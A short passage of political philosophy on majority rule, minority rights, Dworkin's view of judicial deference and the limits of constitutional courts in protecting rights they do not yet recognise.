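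That leaves the majority in charge. A legislature could record a wrong for years and give it a weight of zero because the people who suffer it are few or unpopular. Dworkin thought judges should defer less to the majority when minority rights are at stake. A constitutional court could set a minimum that binds every legislature. But it could do this only for rights it already recognised, so people with a new moral concept would probably have to persuade the court as well.
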